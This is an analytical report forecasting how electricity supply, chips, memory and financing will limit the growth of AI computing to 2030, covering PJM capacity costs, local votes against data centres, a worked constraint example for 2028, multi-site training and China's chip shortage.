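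Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates that data centres account for $6.3 billion of these charges in the latest auction and $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the total for the last four auctions, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Much of this is for data centres that don't exist yet. They accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction, Utility Dive reports. If those sites open late or never open, customers will still have paid the higher price.

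The monitor's estimate compares the auction with and without data centres. In the example above, this method would attribute the whole $8.8 billion increase to the last gigawatt of demand. But one more gigawatt of cheap power plants would have prevented the same increase, so the method could equally attribute it to a plant closure or a slow connection queue. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, blame PJM's own modelling errors for $12 billion of costs between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells a rival model of the grid. Both estimates could be roughly right, but adding them together would be a mistake.

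### Why the studies of bills disagree

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared US states between 2019 and 2024 and found that faster growth in electricity demand was associated with lower average prices. The fixed-cost argument implies this result when a grid has spare capacity.

Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University published a study of four major US grids in *Nature Energy* in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026), which relies on the university's announcement, reports their finding that data centre growth led to $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs in 2025. Data centres paid $3.12 billion (38%), and residents paid most of the rest. Lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*.

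Other researchers have found little effect on household bills. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026), at Rutgers University, estimated an increase of $0.90 a month in one test and $1.84 in another, neither statistically significant. It did find some increases four or five years after a data centre opened, but based on less data. A study from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania also found that the effect on residential prices was probably small, according to Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026).

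| Study | What it measured | Area and period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley | Average electricity prices and demand growth | US states, 2019–2024 | Faster growth went with lower prices |
| PJM's market monitor | Auction charges with and without data centres | PJM, last four auctions | Data centres added $29.4 billion |
| Cornell | Infrastructure costs and who paid them | Four US grids, 2025 | Data centres paid 38% of $8.25 billion |
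| Rutgers | Household bills, allowing for other local differences | Places with and without data centres | $0.90 to $1.84 a month, not significant |

Timing explains part of the disagreement, because the Lawrence Berkeley data end in 2024 and PJM's customers only started paying the $269.92 price in June 2025. An average price can also fall without anybody's bill changing, because large users usually pay a lower rate than households, so adding one lowers the average. Cheap power also attracts data centres, so some of the link probably comes from low prices causing growth.

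The local comparisons miss any cost that towns share. If a data centre in Virginia raises the capacity price throughout PJM, a household in a New Jersey town without a data centre pays the increase too. Spread evenly over PJM's 67 million people, the monitor's $6.3 billion would come to about $8 a month per person, although businesses would pay much of that.

The Cornell figure is a share of one kind of cost. It doesn't show whether bills rose overall, because data centres also help pay for older equipment. The evidence as a whole suggests that data centres have raised bills in PJM since 2025, and may well have lowered them in places with spare capacity in power plants and lines.

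High electricity prices alone will hardly slow AI companies. At $325 per megawatt per day, capacity for a 131 MW site costs about $16 million a year, while a year's delay would cost it about $2.1 billion in lost computing. High prices matter to a forecast mainly because they turn voters and regulators against new projects.

### Votes and moratoria

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They voted against data centres on 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Five Ohio communities, including Piqua and Urbana, approved outright bans. Four others banned data centres that use more than 25 MW, which is enough to power about 19,000 H100s. That limit allows an ordinary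 data centre but rules out anything close to the size of a leading AI site.

The count may overstate the opposition, because each measure covers one community, some of the Illinois questions were only advisory, and such questions tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry about a project. But the opposition extends beyond those towns. In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

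State governments can do far more than towns to slow construction, and Texas is the state to watch. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet to pass restrictions. James Talarico, elected to the US Senate, wants to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres, which could cost the state a projected $3.3 billion. The legislature meets in January 2027, so the moratorium would be short, and what the legislature then passes matters much more. Ending the exemption would make building in Texas more expensive but wouldn't prevent it.

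Texas had about 19% of US data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, according to BloombergNEF. If it kept that share of the roughly 14 GW that the firm expects the country to add each year, a one-year halt there would delay about 2.7 GW. Most of the effect would come a year or two later, because work on sites already under construction would probably continue.

### State and federal rules

Some states accept data centres but try to keep other customers from bearing the cost. Delaware requires data centres to bring their own power. This protects households but can make construction much slower, because gas turbines ordered now may not arrive until 2031. The rule would have little effect on a company that already has turbines on order, but a newcomer might have to build elsewhere.

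Special tariffs such as Ohio Power's are a milder constraint. They require the data centre, rather than its neighbours, to pay for a new line if the project shrinks or closes early. They may even speed up serious projects by removing speculative ones from the queue.

In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules, because everyone buys capacity in the same auction. He wants data centres to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction.

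The federal government has mostly tried to speed up grid connections. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to justify or rewrite their rules for large users. The orders cover how operators study new requests, who pays for lines, and what terms they offer to flexible users and to sites with their own power plants. E&E News' *FERC acts to force US markets to protect electricity ratepayers* reports that FERC decided against a single nationwide rule. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the order for PJM, one of the six operators, left open who pays for upgrades to the wider network (Howland 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

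By mid-November the operators had filed their proposals. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM wants to study large users and power plants together in a single one-year review. If PJM can manage it, that would be a big improvement on the recent wait of nearly three years for power plants. Utilities would still need time to build the lines. ERCOT, the Texas operator, isn't one of the six, and the orders don't give companies the right to build in towns that have banned data centres.

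In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large users that don't bring matching new generation. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. The decision sets back flexible demand, which supplies 14 GW of the 52 GW estimate, though companies can still volunteer for cuts.

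PJM's plan to buy more capacity to address the shortage has also been delayed. The one-time "backstop" purchase of about 6,800 MW, with contracts of up to 15 years, was planned for September 2026. FERC suspended the plan for five months, and PJM (2026) now hopes to start on 1 March 2027. The amended plan assigns the cost to the areas where demand from large users is growing. At the maximum average price of $555 per megawatt per day, the full purchase would cost about $1.4 billion a year.

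PJM may turn out to need much less capacity. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that utilities have since lowered their forecasts for large users, and that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM may need as little as 630 MW. New Jersey's investigation found that uncertainty about data-centre demand and PJM's rules was deterring investors in power plants. The size of the fall in forecast demand within a few months helps to explain why they were reluctant to invest.

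### How to count a refused project

When a town rejects a data centre, the project may be cancelled, delayed or moved elsewhere. It may also never have had a customer. For example, a 1 GW site that would have opened at the start of 2028 and run continuously would have contributed 3 GW-years to a forecast that runs to the end of 2030, where one GW-year is the output of 1 GW running for a year.

| What happens to the project | Capacity missing at the end of 2030 | Operation lost by then |
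|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds it or a replacement | 1 GW | 3 GW-years |
| It opens on the same site two years late | None | 2 GW-years |
| It opens elsewhere one year late | None | 1 GW-year |
| It was a duplicate or had no customer | None | None |

Suppose a forecaster gives these outcomes chances of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. The expected loss of capacity in 2030 is only 0.1 GW, but the expected loss of operation is 1.1 GW-years, more than a third of what the site would have provided. Local opposition can therefore barely change a forecast of capacity in 2030 and still deprive AI companies of a lot of computing in the meantime.

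The chances are hard to estimate because reporters who cover cancelled projects rarely follow up on where the computers went. The US Energy Department has asked for continuous tracking of whether projects enter service or are "delayed, reduced, or cancelled", according to Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*. The department wants to charge costs to the right customers, but the tracking would also be very useful to forecasters. For now, forecasters have only hints. When PJM lowered an earlier demand forecast, Jefferies attributed the change to delays rather than weaker demand, Utility Dive reports.

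For a move to preserve the country's total capacity, the new location must also have spare power. Otherwise the project takes a connection that another data centre would have used. Moving may also get harder. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber expect disputes over sites to be increasingly concentrated in the least densely populated communities. Rural residents are already more worried about data centres than people in cities and suburbs, according to a survey in Investigate Midwest's *Data centers have moved into rural America. So have the concerns* (2026).

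Scattered local bans would probably reduce the 52 GW by no more than a few gigawatts, because the turbines and solar panels that account for most of it can go to other towns. A lasting ban in a large state would have a larger effect. If 19% of the new capacity were in Texas, a ban there until the end of 2030 would remove about 10 GW, assuming no project moved and the ban also stopped sites under construction. Growth in the world's AI capacity would then slow from about 29% a year to 26%.

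## Deciding which shortage limits computing first

New power can probably support growth of about 29% a year in the world's AI capacity, but it only sets the pace if chips, memory and money would allow more. To find out, a forecaster picks a date, estimates how much compute each input would allow if the others were plentiful, and takes the smallest figure:

compute = min(power limit, chip limit, memory limit, money limit)

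Finding the first shortage requires comparing the limits as amounts in the same unit, because growth rates alone can mislead. The inputs to a Stanford course model include annual growth of 45% for chip production and 15% for energy capacity, and energy is the bottleneck in that model. But at those rates, a company that starts with twice the power its chips need would take three years to run short of power.

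### Epoch AI's 2024 study

In August 2024, Epoch AI applied this test to the largest single training run that would be possible in 2030. It considered four limits.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030, in FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 2–45 GW for one developer, across several US sites |
| Chips | 1 × 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 20–400 million H100-equivalents |
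| Data | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> | Text, images, audio and video |
| Latency | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 1 × 10<sup>32</sup> | Steps that chips must do one after another |

The latency limit exists because training can't start on a batch of data until the model has been updated on the previous one. Bigger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size the extra data in each batch adds little. A very large model therefore needs a long sequence of steps no matter how many chips the developer has.

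Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, some 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, was likely to be feasible by 2030. Power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips. The power estimate started with 40 GW of US data centre capacity growing 15% a year, which gives about 90 GW in 2030. Other computing would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of that and put 80% of its share, about 8 GW, into one run, which is more than the 6 GW or so that a run of this size would need.

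The US reached that 30 GW about four years early. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the US. With 60–72% of the world's roughly 50 GW, the country had 30–36 GW of AI capacity in late 2026. The 2024 study took its growth rates partly from utilities' plans and warned that the result was probably conservative. Because its forecast was too low, there is good reason to treat any estimate of the power limit as uncertain, including the 29% a year above.

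Data and latency limit a single training run, but not the experiments and inference that take up most AI compute. Power, chips, memory and money are the inputs that limit total compute.

### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging joins the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of the world's supply of each component goes to Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD.

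Packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four companies used nearly all that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could supply. After TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, memory became the bottleneck, and by the second half of 2025 the four were using nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They used only about 11% of the most advanced processor wafers, so they could get more by outbidding phone and PC makers. Epoch AI expects processors to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, as new AI chips move to a more advanced manufacturing process.

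The memory shortage shows up in prices. SK Hynix, a South Korean company that supplies HBM to Nvidia, made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won in its latest quarter, a margin of 80%. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that customers have signed long-term agreements for more than half of the company's 2027 and 2028 capacity. Samsung expects significant shortages through at least 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK Hynix warn AI-driven memory shortages could last until 2027*.

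How long the shortage will last is less certain. *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (Roach, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive expects the shortage to be worst in 2027. He made that forecast on the day SK Hynix listed its shares on Nasdaq, when the company had an obvious interest in investors believing him. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' fears of a glut, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity.

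Orders for 2028 suggest that the shortage will continue, but they may be inflated. The South Korean brokerage Meritz Securities estimates that Broadcom, Nvidia, Google and AMD want 95–100 billion gigabits of HBM that year (박, 2026, *2028년 HBM 벌써 동났다?*). Market researchers expect the whole market to be about 55 billion. Broadcom ships Google's AI chips, so the two companies' requests may partly cover the same memory. Even without Google's 20 billion gigabits, demand would be about 40% above the forecast.

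Memory makers can't close a gap like that quickly. Meritz expects money invested now to raise output only from the middle or end of 2028. Converting existing production lines to HBM would mean losing three or four units of ordinary memory for each unit of HBM gained.

Despite these shortages, chip output has kept growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth shows some signs of slowing further, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

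### Money

Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies would then have to pay for further growth by borrowing, selling shares or drawing on savings.

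Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a useful test of how much lenders will provide. It announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing the programme.

Most of the debt pays for chips. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys more than 1 GW of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover much of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such support and is repaid last, so it pays 8.5%. A further $15.2 billion pays for data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power, and Google has promised to cover some of those lenders' losses if the rent stops.

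Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers. The Anthropic case shows that lenders will directly accept some of a young company's risk. But Broadcom and Google both supply this building boom, so if demand for AI fell far enough for Anthropic to miss payments, their own AI income would probably be falling too, and other developers might be calling on similar promises.

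The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck, which goes further than critics of Epoch AI's position on power usually do. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. SK Hynix's shares had already lost half their mid-year value by late October, which Ganglani attributes partly to fears that AI spending would slow.

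### A worked example for 2028

The test can be applied to the AI capacity the world could add during 2028, measured in gigawatts of facility power. Estimating each limit requires an assumption.

- **Power.** If the US builds 60% of new capacity, its 52 GW of dependable power for AI corresponds to 87 GW worldwide from 2027 to 2030, or about 22 GW a year.
- **Money.** Epoch AI's article on frontier labs supposes that AI capital spending might be $1 trillion in 2027. The example adds 30% for 2028. It uses a cost of $40 billion per gigawatt, midway between $30 billion, a figure Epoch AI has used, and the $50 billion that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives as the upper end.
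- **Memory.** The forecast of 55 billion gigabits is 6.9 billion gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's B300 chip carries 288 GB and needs roughly 3 kW of facility power, so the example allows 100 GB for each kilowatt.
- **Chips.** The world probably added about 24 GW of AI chips in 2026. Computing capacity added each year grows 2.5-fold and chips become 40% more efficient, so the power they need grows about 1.8-fold a year.

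The last column converts power to compute. New sites in late 2026 need about 1.2 kW of facility power for each H100-equivalent, and two more years of 40% annual efficiency gains would reduce that to 0.61 kW.

| Input | New capacity it would allow in 2028 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 22 GW | 36 million |
| Money | 32 GW | 53 million |
| Memory | 69 GW | 113 million |
| Chips | 76 GW | 125 million |

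Power is the smallest figure, so it limits computing first under these assumptions. The chip figure is a trend rather than a true ceiling, but a separate estimate supports it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that the lithography machines that print the finest circuits could produce 390–430 GW of AI chips between 2026 and 2031, or about 65–72 GW a year, if half their capacity went to AI.

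Changing one assumption at a time shows how firm the answer is.

| Change | Binding constraint | New capacity in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Power | 22 GW |
| Low estimate of power supply | Power | 13 GW |
| High estimate of power supply (34 GW) | Money | 32 GW |
| Spending falls to $700 billion | Money | 17 GW |
| Memory output is half the forecast | Power | 22 GW |
| Chips need twice as much memory per kilowatt | Power | 22 GW |

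Money becomes the binding constraint in 2028 if spending that year falls below about $880 billion, which is less than the industry's current annual rate, or if power supply turns out much better than expected. Memory probably limited output in 2026, but it is far from being the binding constraint in 2028.

The power figure is the most doubtful. It is slightly below what the industry installed in 2026, and the 2024 study shows how easily such estimates turn out too low. Retiring 5 GW of old chips would also let owners run 27 GW of new chips in 2028 instead of 22 GW. A sensible forecast would be 22–32 GW of new capacity, with nearly as much weight on the high estimate of power supply as on the central one.

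A shortage of power or money could also lead to a memory glut. If either limits new capacity to about 30 GW, as in the example, AI companies can't use most of the memory that forecasters expect factories to make, let alone the amount they are asking for. They would then cut their orders, and the memory shortage could end well before 2030.

If 22 GW were added in each of 2027 and 2028, the world's AI compute would grow from roughly 37 million H100-equivalents to 98 million, or about 1.6-fold a year. Under the high estimate of power supply, money would limit additions to 25 GW in 2027 and 32 GW in 2028, and compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year. If chips and memory were the only limits, compute would grow about 2.3-fold a year.

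Leading developers can grow faster than world compute for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year. If world compute grows only 1.6-fold a year, two companies that start with 20% of it and grow fourfold a year would need all of it in less than two years. So a power shortage that begins in 2027 might hardly affect the leading developers until 2028, while smaller companies would face higher prices much sooner.

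### The dispute over electricity

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that electricity is already the tightest limit on computing. According to the paper, data-centre developers care more about how soon they can get power than about its price, and the biggest cloud companies can't get enough electricity to run the chips they already own.

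CSIS also argues that the US has practically no spare generating capacity. Total capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, but coal plants have closed and much of the growth was wind and solar, which grid operators can't count on at peak demand. This is compatible with the Duke University estimate of 76 GW, because that estimate assumes data centres cut their use at peak hours.

Several company heads agree with CSIS. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would probably build bigger clusters "if we could get the energy to do it". John Ketchum, head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work".

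The claim about idle chips would nearly settle the matter if it were true across the industry, but chips would then be spending longer and longer in storage. In May 2025, CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, took about three months to put delivered chips to use, and later that year it took only weeks. CoreWeave is only one company, but its faster turnaround and the record profits of memory makers suggest that chips were at least as scarce as power by early 2026. CSIS was writing in 2025, before the memory shortage became severe.

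Epoch AI replied in December 2025 that the chips in a leading data centre cost roughly ten times as much as the power. At that ratio, tripling the price of power raises the combined cost from 11 units to 13, or about 18%. A company that has decided to spend billions on chips will pay that rather than leave them idle. Epoch AI therefore expects power problems to add months, but not years, to construction times.

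The argument explains why high prices won't stop AI companies from building, but the companies may still be unable to get power sooner, because willingness to pay doesn't by itself shorten a queue.

AI companies can get turbines sooner by outbidding other buyers, who then wait longer, but this helps only up to a point. The 52 GW estimate includes 12 GW for AI out of the 32 GW of dependable power from new gas plants on the US grid. If AI companies bought all of it, they would gain 20 GW over four years. They can also pay for new factories and for faster but more expensive equipment, such as small turbines or solar panels with batteries. Some large customers have reportedly offered to finance new production lines for SK Hynix. But new factories take years to build, and paying more does not make a regulator finish a grid study or persuade a town to accept a site.

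Whether the delay is months or years depends mostly on how much power AI companies want. Epoch AI assumed that AI in the US would need 100 GW by 2030. Starting from 30–36 GW and adding 13 GW a year, the country would be 12–18 GW short at the end of 2030 and catch up 11 to 17 months later. There would be no shortfall under the high estimate of supply, and a delay of four years or more under the low one.

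If chip output kept growing at its recent rate, though, the US would need 100 GW by about the end of 2028, roughly three years before the power supply would be ready. "Months" is therefore too short an estimate of the delay in this case, although it is about right for the demand that Epoch AI assumed. In practice, companies would probably buy fewer chips rather than store them for three years, so the power shortage would show up as slower chip sales.

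### Training across several sites

A country with enough power in total may not have enough in one place. No site operating today could host the 4–16 GW training run that EPRI and Epoch AI forecast for 2030. A developer can link smaller sites instead, and Epoch AI worked out in detail how one might do this for a 10 GW run.

The design links 23 sites in the eastern US with 4,800 km of optical fibre. Each site is beside a gas plant with 300–800 MW of spare capacity. Together, the sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia chips. At 30% of their peak speed, the chips could perform 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4.

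Every site keeps a full copy of the model. For each batch of data, the training works like this:

1. Each site processes its share of the batch and calculates how the model's parameters should change.
2. The sites send these changes around the network and combine them.
3. Every site applies the same combined update and starts on the next batch.

The run would need about 1.8 million updates, so the sites would have about 4.8 seconds for each one to finish in 100 days. Epoch AI wanted communication to add no more than 5% to that time, or about a quarter of a second. Light travels through 4,800 km of fibre in only 24 milliseconds, but sending the changes for a model with 72 trillion parameters takes longer. Sending them within the limit would require a connection of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable.

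Linking the data centres would add little to the project's cost. The fibre would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million, compared with roughly $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers. Parts of this method are already in use. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes Microsoft and Google as building linked sites of about 1 GW each.

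The disadvantages of linking data center sites for training are mostly practical. More links mean more things that can break, and the developer needs permits in many states. Future training methods might also need more communication than the network can carry. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and link them only when they have no better option.

Spreading out a run makes power easier to find, but the 10 GW still counts against the roughly 22 GW that the world can add in a year. The spare capacity in this design comes from plants that mainly run when demand peaks, so the sites would have to cut their use at those times. Each update needs results from every site, so a cut at one would hold up the other 22 sites unless the developer quickly moved its share of the work elsewhere. Linked sites therefore weaken the argument that a lack of 5 GW locations will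 stop large training runs, but they have little effect on the limit for total compute.

### China's shortage of chips

In China, by contrast, chips appear to limit computing before energy does. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy, but the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing. About 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, counting chips made there.

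Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, runs a site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that illustrates this. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 170 MW of IT power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. In early November 2026, Epoch AI put its computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 has since grown, and by the end of the month the share had fallen to about 5.5%.

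Horinger needs 2.1 kW of IT power for each H100-equivalent, 2.5 times as much as Colossus 2. To match Colossus 2 with the type of chips used at Horinger, Huawei would need about 3.1 GW of IT power and 18 times as many chips as it has there. The chips would be harder to get than the power. Epoch AI's estimates for the site assume that only about 76% of the racks are in use, the rate reported for data centres in the area. Empty racks could mean a lack of customers, but they aren't evidence of a power shortage.

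Chinese chip production depends heavily on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because US export controls restrict its sale to China. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia's chips also do more calculation with each gigabyte, and that advantage will grow from nearly threefold in 2026 to ninefold in 2028. Together, these differences give Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's computing output in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in enough memory to match Nvidia in 2028, it would produce only about a ninth as much compute.

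Software makes the computing gap between China and the West wider than chip counts alone indicate. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them.

While chips are this scarce in China, more power plants would add very little to its compute, though Jensen Huang has cited the country's lead in electricity to argue that it will win the AI race. A change in US export rules could add much more. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. At about 1.7 kW of facility power each, those chips would need roughly 5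 GW.

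## Estimating how far slower computing growth would slow AI

Shortages of power and money could hold growth in the world's AI compute to 1.6- or 1.8-fold a year in 2027 and 2028. Epoch AI estimates that developers have increased the compute used to train leading language models much faster, about fivefold a year since 2020. How much such a slowdown would delay AI depends mainly on whether researchers could keep improving their methods at the same speed with fewer new chips.

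### Measuring progress in effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If physical compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. If growth in physical compute then slows to twofold a year while efficiency still grows threefold, effective compute grows sixfold.

That looks like less than half the progress. But models improve by roughly equal steps each time effective compute multiplies, so the right comparison is between logarithms:

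log 6 ÷ log 13.5 = 0.69

The developer makes progress at 69% of the old pace, so what used to take 12 months takes about 17. If efficiency growth slows in the same proportion as compute growth, the pace falls to 46% of the old one (log 2 ÷ log 4.5), and the same progress takes 26 months.

Newer estimates change the inputs a little. Epoch AI estimates that compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% range of four to six. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. This is near the middle of the two- to sixfold range that Bengio and colleagues cite, but the 95% interval from Whitfill and colleagues runs from about 2 to 37. The table starts from 5 and 3.5 and takes the slower growth rates from the estimates for 2027 and 2028.

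| Growth in compute per year | Pace if methods are unaffected | Pace if methods slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3× (only chips and memory limit it) | 73% (16 months per former year) | 52% (23 months) |
| 1.8× (high estimate of power supply) | 64% (19 months) | 37% (33 months) |
| 1.6× (central estimate of power supply) | 60% (20 months) | 29% (41 months) |

These rows apply to a leading developer once it can no longer gain compute by taking a larger share of the world's supply, so the slowdown would probably come in 2028 or later.

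The last column doesn't depend on how fast methods have been improving, because that rate cancels out. The middle column depends on it somewhat. With compute growing 1.6-fold, the pace is 51% if efficiency grows twofold a year and about two-thirds if it grows sixfold. The two columns differ by more than that, so a forecaster learns more from finding out whether better methods depend on compute than from measuring past algorithmic progress more precisely.

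### Why better methods need compute

Experiments aren't the only reason better methods need compute. Some methods also save far more on large models than on small ones.

In the best-known measurement of algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues (2024) found that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to work out which inventions produced that gain (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). They trained small language models, removed modern improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

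Most of the missing gain seems to come from inventions whose value grows with scale. The researchers trained transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and LSTMs, the older design they replaced. A transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly poor score, and 29 times less to reach a better one. If the trend holds up to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, switching to transformers cut the compute needed at that scale by a factor of about 350. Correcting the balance between parameters and data cut it by another factor of 3.7.

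Adding the smaller improvements gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.83-fold a year in the study by Ho and colleagues. On a log scale, 88% of the reconstructed gain depends on scale. If future gains depended on scale to the same degree, slowing compute growth to 1.6-fold a year would cut AI progress to about 33% of its former pace, close to the 29% in the table, even if researchers kept inventing at the same rate.

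I would not put much weight on the exact figure because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers roughly a millionfold increase in compute.

The result is also sensitive to how well LSTMs scale, which few researchers have studied. The study stops in 2023, so it leaves out most of the gains from reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

History may also be a poor guide to what researchers would do under a shortage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case with the formula

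capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. With *T* at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 100 achieves nothing until the developer gets more compute. The paper then offers another explanation for the results of Gundlach and colleagues: researchers may have developed methods that suit large models precisely because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing so fast, they could look for methods that work at a fixed size. Nobody has tested how much they would find.

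### How compute slowdowns affect time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes successfully half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues connect it to compute with two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−β</sup> × *E*<sup>λ</sup>

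Here *Y* is the time horizon, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *C* is training compute and *E* is experiment compute. The exponent λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When experiment compute grows steadily, the log growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times that of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute grow together, halving their growth rate therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This model of research gives the result in the last column of the table above.

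The researchers tested part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their methods and differ mainly in compute. Within each family, time horizon rose with training compute along a nearly straight line on log scales, and ten times the compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The largest models fell slightly below the line. If the same happens at the frontier, slower compute growth would delay AI progress more than the line implies.

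If human researchers also contribute to better methods and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts growth in time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. People make little difference in this calculation because a company can't hire them very quickly, but that limit might not apply to AI systems that do research.

The model also assumes that time horizons have grown at a constant rate, and newer data cast doubt on that. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. A new way of training can apparently speed up progress for a year or two without a matching change in compute growth.

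### Can AI researchers make up for scarce chips?

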